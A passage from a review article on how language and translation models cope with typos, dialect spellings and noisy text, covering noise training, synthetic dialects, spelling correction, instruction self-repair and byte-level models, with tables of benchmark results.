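| South Tyrolean | 59.5% | 90.4% | 91.5% | 96.3% |
| Dutch | 37.0% | 73.1% | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| Danish | 38.8% | 65.5% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| English | 78.0% | 78.2% | 91.3% | 89.5% |
| Italian | 21.3% | 44.5% | 73.3% | 74.7% |

Training on noisy text improved the German model by a very large margin and did not make it worse at standard German. But with the multilingual model, it clearly helped only with the two dialects. It helped where the model had not read the language before, so it probably helps current models less, since they have read some text in hundreds of languages.

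Srivastava and Chiang's explanation for the pattern is not fully convincing. They suggest that noise helps when two languages share most of their tokens and the unshared ones are short. By this measure, Italian and Swiss German are about equally close to German. The share of tokens in common with German is 84.1% for Italian and 84.7% for Swiss German, and the unshared tokens are nearly the same length. Yet after noise training, the German model scored 94.6% on Swiss German and 44.5% on Italian.

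The effect of noise also depends on the task. A command's purpose often depends on one key word, so a model that recognises "sunnig" can often identify the purpose. Noise did not help models classify the sentiment of tweets in Latin American Spanish, where the varieties differ more in vocabulary than in spelling. In news topic classification, noise lowered accuracy on transfer from Romanian to Moldavian by about one to six points, although Aepli and Sennrich had found a gain of 1.4 points for the same pair with a different model.

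### When random letters are not enough

Translation is harder for a model because the model has to work out what every word means. In *DialUp! Modeling the Language Continuum*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared random noise with imitation dialects. Their program changes sounds, endings and small words in a standard language according to consistent rules, so a given sound becomes a similar one throughout. For example, the Italian "accetta con riluttanza" ("accepts reluctantly") becomes "acceddu gen riluttanza". They fine-tuned two translation models on 100,000 sentence pairs per language family and tested them on 49 related languages.

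The table shows BLEU scores for one of them, Meta's M2M-100, on the languages it translated badly to begin with. The last three columns show the change after fine-tuning.

| Family (training language) | Before | Clean text | Random noise | Imitation dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance (Italian) | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +11.5 |
| Indic (Hindi) | 12.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +5.0 |
| French creoles (Haitian) | 5.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +2.7 |
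| Turkic (Turkish) | 5.0 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| Austronesian (Indonesian) | 10.8 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +1.9 |
| Arabic (Standard Arabic) | 20.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +1.0 |

Training on random noise or clean text produced the same average gain of 0.4 points, while training on imitation dialects produced a gain of 4.1. Results were similar for Aya-23, a language model with eight billion parameters, which gained 0.1 points from random noise, 0.1 from clean text and 3.2 from imitation dialects. For the Indic languages, changing only the sounds at the right rate worked about as well as the full set of rules. Arabic gained least, perhaps because words are often pronounced differently across its dialects but spelled the same way.

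This result differs from the earlier studies, where Aepli and Sennrich tried more linguistically motivated replacements and found little difference. The task is probably part of the reason, since a model can label "sunnig" as an adjective without knowing that it means "sunny", but can't translate it without knowing that. The random noise was also weaker than it could have been, because it replaced letters and whole words but never deleted or inserted a letter. In Karpukhin and colleagues' German experiments, replacement was the only edit that did not help on its own. Random deletions and insertions might have closed some of the gap.

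Bafna and colleagues suspect that their method works best on languages moderately distant from the training language. Very close relatives such as Malay and Indonesian gained little because the model already handled them well. Distant languages such as Samoan also gained little, because they share too few words with the training language. This pattern is only suggestive, since most families cover a narrow range of distances. The starting score predicted gains better. Models tended to gain more on languages they had translated worse before training, with a correlation between starting score and gain of about −0.5 for both models.

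## Robustness without noise training

Noise training would be unnecessary if ordinary progress made models robust. Translation models had gained much of this robustness by 2024, when Peters and Martins compared four systems. OPUS is a family of small models, each trained from scratch for one language pair. Meta's NLLB has 3.3 billion parameters and covers 202 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose model from OpenAI. None of the open systems used a technique designed for robustness, and OpenAI has not said how it trained GPT-3.5.

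The table shows the slope of each system's losses, which estimates how many COMET points it would lose if every word contained an error.

| Errors | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, swapped letters | 73.6 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 3.9 |
| English to German, missing letter | 69.4 | 22.1 | 18.4 | 6.6 |
| English to German, doubled letter | 56.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| English to German, wrong key | 74.1 | 26.2 | 28.6 | 8.2 |
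| Korean to English, swapped letters | 50.0 | 22.9 | 26.2 | 20.9 |
| Korean to English, wrong key | 38.5 | 26.4 | 23.8 | 16.3 |

On clean English-to-German text, OPUS scored 84.6 and GPT-3.5 scored 88.5. By this estimate, GPT-3.5 would translate a text with swapped letters in every word about as well as OPUS translates a clean one. If the losses were proportional to the share of words affected, swapping letters in a tenth of the words would lower OPUS's score by about seven points and GPT-3.5's by less than half a point. Noise training would then have very little loss to recover in GPT-3.5.

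The evidence for robustness without noise training is weaker for Korean. Swapping letters lowered GPT-3.5's score by only 4.4 points when it translated from German to English, but by 20.9 points from Korean, where it did hardly better than NLLB.

Robust translation systems can also make mistakes that are hard to notice. When Peters and Martins swapped letters in French text, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept writing fluent English even as the errors increased. A reader who doesn't know French would have little reason to suspect a mistranslation.

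### Errors in real posts

The newer systems also did better on Reddit comments. From English to French, OPUS scored 77.5, NLLB 79.2, Tower 80.7 and GPT-3.5 81.3. But these comments have no clean versions, so the ranking may show only that the newer systems are better at translating informal text.

Peters and Martins therefore also used MultiLexNorm, a collection of social media posts, mostly from Twitter, with hand-corrected versions. It has no reference translations, so a trained model estimated the quality of each translation by comparing it with the corrected post. From English to German, translating the original post instead of the corrected one lowered the estimate by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also had the smallest drop in the other three language pairs.

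This is better evidence than the synthetic test because people made the errors, and only about 7% of the English words were non-standard. It supports the view that large models need noise training less than small ones do. It doesn't show that noise training would be useless for them, since the comparison included no large model trained that way.

### Size, tokenisers or training data?

Size alone does not explain why OPUS did badly, though OPUS is at least 14 times smaller than the open systems it was compared with. Peters and Martins repeated the swapped-letter test with other multilingual models. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters held up about as well as the larger version, while M2M-100, with 1.2 billion, did nearly as badly as OPUS.

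Altıntaş and colleagues trained three versions of one model that differed only in size, with 0.3, 1 and 7 billion parameters, and measured average relative drops of 26%, 26% and 22%. Those averages include text changes that have little to do with typing, such as decorative letters and mathematical notation. The differences between sizes were small except on noise, so size probably helps somewhat with typos.

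Results from other tests are mixed on whether larger models are more robust. In the MulTypo results of Zhao and colleagues, the relative drop in performance shrank with model size for Gemma and OLMo but not for Qwen. *LANTERN* (2026) tested open models on perturbed exam questions and found no clear relation between size and robustness. It suggests that the quality of the pre-training data matters, but the lack of a clear relation with size is not evidence for that.

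Tokenisers do not explain the ranking of the translation systems well either. With a wrong key in every English word, the average number of tokens per word rose from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. This difference in disruption is modest compared with the difference in translation quality. In Korean, Tower's tokeniser splits even clean words into more than six pieces, so errors leave more of the original tokens in place. After a swap in every word, the overlap (F1 score) between the clean and noisy tokens was 50% for Tower and 28% for NLLB. Yet Tower lost more translation quality than NLLB on three of the four kinds of Korean error.

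Training data remain a plausible explanation. Web text contains typos, so large models trained on it get unintended noise training. If this is why they are robust, it would mean that noise training works and that web text already contains much of the noise needed for English and German. But none of these studies counted the typos in the training data, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

### Newer models still lose accuracy on other tasks

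Newer models can still have trouble with typos. In the English tests by Zhu and colleagues, even GPT-5.4 lost at least nine points when a tenth of the words had wrong-key typos. GPT-3.5 is several generations older, but its slope implies that it would lose less than one COMET point in translation at the same typo rate.

The two scales aren't comparable, but the tasks probably explain much of the difference. A translation with one wrong word can still score well, whereas a multiple-choice or arithmetic answer is either right or wrong, and one misread word may make it wrong.

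Estimates of the losses on such questions vary widely. With wrong keys in 10% of the words, Llama-3.1-8B lost 5, 16, 18 and 38 points on school arithmetic in different experiments by Zhu and colleagues. The experiments used different subsets of questions and, in some cases, different prompts, but the range is still too wide to put much trust in any single figure. Accuracy fell in every case, though, and larger models also lost accuracy in the Korean tests by Lee and Lee.

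### Correcting the text first

A spelling corrector placed in front of a model leaves the model unchanged, so it also works with commercial systems. Peters and Martins tried two correctors on English text. JamSpell is a simple program that analyzes groups of three words and can process more than 10,000 tokens a second on a laptop. The other is a version of mT5 with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on pairs of misspelled and correct sentences. This second corrector still requires noise training, but in a separate model.

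Correction helped the weakest system, OPUS, most. When at least half of the words contained an error, mT5 raised OPUS's English-to-French score by more than 40 COMET points for some kinds of error. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 got slightly worse. Correcting clean text did little damage, since mT5 lowered scores by at most 0.11 points and JamSpell by at most half a point.

Reddit comments were a different matter. The table shows COMET scores from English to French.

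| Input | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comment | 77.5 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| Corrected by JamSpell | 76.4 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Corrected by mT5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Best of the three for each sentence | 78.7 | 80.1 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Original, after fine-tuning on Reddit | 79.4 | 80.9 | – | – |

Both correctors lowered every system's score by more than a point. Only about 2% of the words in these comments are misspelled, so a corrector has few errors to fix but many slang words and unusual names it can wrongly change. With Tower, mT5 improved the translation of 29% of the sentences and worsened 35%, while JamSpell improved 9% and worsened 24%.

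Even choosing the best version of each sentence, which requires knowing the right translation, gained only about one point. Fine-tuning on real comments gained more for both systems on which Peters and Martins tried it.

A corrector does less harm if it changes less of the text. The French corrector that Yu and colleagues used was limited to a few known kinds of correction. Lee and Lee's method for Korean does not change the question and only determines whether the model should reason before answering.

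Correction was also unreliable for reasoning questions. Zhu and colleagues tested several methods on 100 yes/no reading questions and 100 arithmetic problems. The table shows how many more questions Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with each method than without it. The last row comes from a separate comparison with its own baseline.

| Method | Reading, wrong key | Reading, swapped letters | Arithmetic, wrong key | Arithmetic, swapped letters |
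|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Prompt that allows for noise | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Model rewrites the text itself | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B rewrites the text | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With so few questions, most of the small changes could be due to chance, but the collapse on the reading questions could not. Zhu and colleagues attribute this collapse to the model rewriting parts of the passage on which the answer depended. That may not fully explain it, because accuracy fell to 13% with wrong keys, while guessing on yes/no questions would give about 50%. The rewriting may also have removed the question or changed its form, so that the model no longer answered yes or no.

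Zhu and colleagues argue that correction fails because an error both changes the tokens and draws the model's attention (the weight it gives to each token when processing the others) towards the fragments. But restoring the right spelling also restores the original tokens, and therefore the original attention. When the team put the clean tokens back, accuracy recovered completely, as it must. These correctors therefore failed because they made too many mistakes, not because correction is a flawed method.

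A more cautious corrector, which looked for rare and fragmented words, still restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time. It did not significantly improve accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and task.

Neither correction nor noise training can recover a number that a typo has turned into another, so tests that alter numbers understate both remedies.

### Letting the model repair its instructions

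Models are much better at repairing a short instruction. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* compared several methods on Llama 3 8B and Google's Flan-T5 Large. The tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a text contains the answer to a question, and whether a film review is positive. The researchers damaged only the instruction, such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text", not the text to be classified. They searched for the edits that lowered accuracy most, so the damage was worse than accidental typos usually cause.

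The main method, self-denoising, prompts the model to repair a damaged instruction after showing it a few examples of damaged and repaired instructions. A second version repeats the repair until the instruction stops changing, up to five times. A third version first fine-tunes the model on 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts.

The study compared these with three alternatives:

- generating several versions of the instruction, answering with each and taking a majority vote
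- training the model so that its internal vectors for damaged and clean instructions match
- replacing words until the instruction has low perplexity, meaning that a language model finds it probable.

The table shows the relative drop in accuracy. The last column is the study's average improvement in that drop.

| Method | Letter errors | Replaced words | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% | – |
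| Self-denoising | 1.6% | 13.0% | 41.7% |
| Self-denoising, repeated | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and repeated | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59.2% |
| Majority vote | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| Matching internal vectors | 5.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% |
| Lowering perplexity | 11.0% | 18.2% | −16.3% |

For letter errors, asking the model once to repair the instruction recovered about four-fifths of the lost performance. Repeating the request made little difference, and the version fine-tuned on damaged text did worse. That version has a higher average only because it did better on replaced words, where "Evaluate the sentiment" might become "Estimating the emotion". Since fine-tuning on damaged text is a form of noise training, the two versions without it are better evidence that models can handle noise without such training.

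This success probably doesn't extend to longer texts. A one-line instruction for a common task has an obvious correct form, but a passage may contain names and facts that the model can only guess at. When developers write an instruction once and use it thousands of times, they can more simply proofread it. Self-denoising is more useful when users type their own instructions.

Sometimes a model understands the question but gives its answer in the wrong form. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that small irregularities in spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:", lowered a small Gemma model's accuracy on common-sense questions from 43% to 0%. Guessing would have scored above zero, so the model must have stopped giving answers that the scoring program recognised. Telling it which answers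 were possible and penalising all other output tokens brought accuracy back to over 40%. This is a simple fix for multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't help a model read misspelled words.

### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model reads text as individual bytes, so it has no subwords for a typo to break. An English letter takes one byte, and a Chinese character usually takes three. ByT5, an early byte-level model from Google, has a vocabulary of only 259 entries. If someone types "doctro" for "doctor", only two of the six bytes change.

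The drawback of processing every byte separately is that it takes more computation. A token in Meta's Llama 3 covers 4.4 bytes on average, so a byte-level model needs more than four times as many steps for the same text.

Typos still affect models that read bytes. Such a model has to learn that an altered sequence of bytes means the same word. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 otherwise identical models, one of which used ByT5's bytes instead of subwords. Under noise, a category that includes typos, scanning errors and spacing errors, its relative drop was 14% in English and 18% in the other languages, compared with averages of 15% and 21% for all 14 models. The byte model had a clearer advantage on English spelling and grammar mistakes (4% against 11%) and none on changes to accents and similar marks (44% for both).

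Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, reduced the cost by grouping bytes into patches of varying length. Their model, BLT, works in four steps:

1. A small language model estimates the probability *p* of each possible next byte and calculates the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*. High entropy means that the next byte is hard to predict.
2. A new patch starts wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. In an answer to "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the "M" of "Mozart" is hard to predict, but the letters after it are easy and can share a patch.
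3. A small encoder combines the bytes of each patch into one vector, and a large model processes these vectors.
4. A small decoder turns the large model's output back into bytes.

The large model accounts for most of the computation, so longer patches reduce the total. Pagnoni and colleagues report that BLT can match Llama 3 with the same amount of training computation, or reduce computation at inference by up to half with slightly lower scores.

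The table compares the robustness of three models on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the right continuation of a text from four options. The models are BLT, a Llama 3 model trained on the same data, and Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16 times as much. All three have eight billion parameters.

| Change to the text | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
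| 10% of characters missing | 53.8% | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0% | 61.5% | 66.6% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 76.5% | 77.3% |
| All capitals, with spaces between letters | 45.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Average of the five changes | 56.9% | 64.3% | 64.3% |

BLT is clearly more robust than the Llama 3 model trained on the same data, but much of its advantage comes from changes that typists rarely make. Missing characters are the closest to real typos, and they lowered BLT's score by 22.4 points and Llama 3's by 25.3. On another test, BLT spelled words with 99.9% accuracy and the same Llama 3 model with 1.1%, so knowing how words are spelled evidently isn't enough to make a model robust to typos.

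Training on more data raised the average score on noisy text by as much as using bytes as input did. Llama 3.1, which was trained on more data than Llama 3, scored 7.4 points higher on noisy text but only 1.6 points higher on clean text. This would be expected if models learn to handle typos from examples in web text, although the two models' training data may also differ in other ways.

Results for smaller models fit this pattern. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduced H-Net, a byte-level model that learns where to divide the text during training. Its two token-based comparison models, trained on filtered educational web pages, fell from 54.5% to 30.9% and from 58.0% to 32.3% on nearly the same HellaSwag test. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, they kept about a fifth of their scores, while Llama 3 kept 59%, and BLT and Llama 3.1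 kept 71%. The smaller models had less capacity and different training data, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. All the byte-level models in the H-Net study were more robust than the token-based ones, and none had trained on added noise.

Later work confirms the advantage but offers little evidence on ordinary typos. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports 39.7% on HellaSwag in capitals for a byte-level model with 1.3 billion parameters, against 29.6% for a token-based Llama 3.2. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) reports a smaller drop in performance for its model than for a token-based one when a tenth of the characters in each word were shuffled, replaced or deleted. The difference was again largest for text in capitals, where the token-based model's performance dropped three times as much. The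 byte-level model also handled unfinished words better. Given "The quick brown fox jumps over the la", it continued with "zy dog", while the token-based model repeated "la".

Byte-level models may be especially useful for languages with little training data. When translating clean text into English, BLT scored 12.7 BLEU from Bengali and 7.4 from Georgian, while the Llama 3 model trained on the same data scored 4.7 and 1.7. BLT's scores are still low, but they are large improvements.

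Developers who already have a token-based model can convert it to a byte-level model, but it may lose accuracy. Pagnoni and colleagues started BLT from the weights of Llama 3.1 and trained it further. Its score on broad exam questions fell only from 66.3% to 63.7%, but its score on easy science questions fell from 83.4% to 66.6%. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) also converted existing models and found that further fine-tuning could make them more sensitive to some changes in the text.

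### Choosing a more robust model

Most developers use existing models, which differ greatly in how well they handle typos. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, typos in voice commands lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.3 points, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 6.9 and Qwen2-7B-Instruct by 11.7. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason, lost 25.9 points. All four have seven or eight billion parameters, so size can't explain the differences. The test was small, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but a range from 1 to 26 points is too wide to be mostly chance.

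The study recommends Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for input that is likely to contain typos, but its figures give little support for choosing it over Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Typos lowered Qwen2's score far more, but its score without typos was more than nine points higher. With typos, the two models scored nearly the same, 60.1% for Qwen2 and 61.1% for Qwen2.5. On these figures, Qwen2.5 would answer more commands correctly only if over 90% of them contained typos like those in the test.
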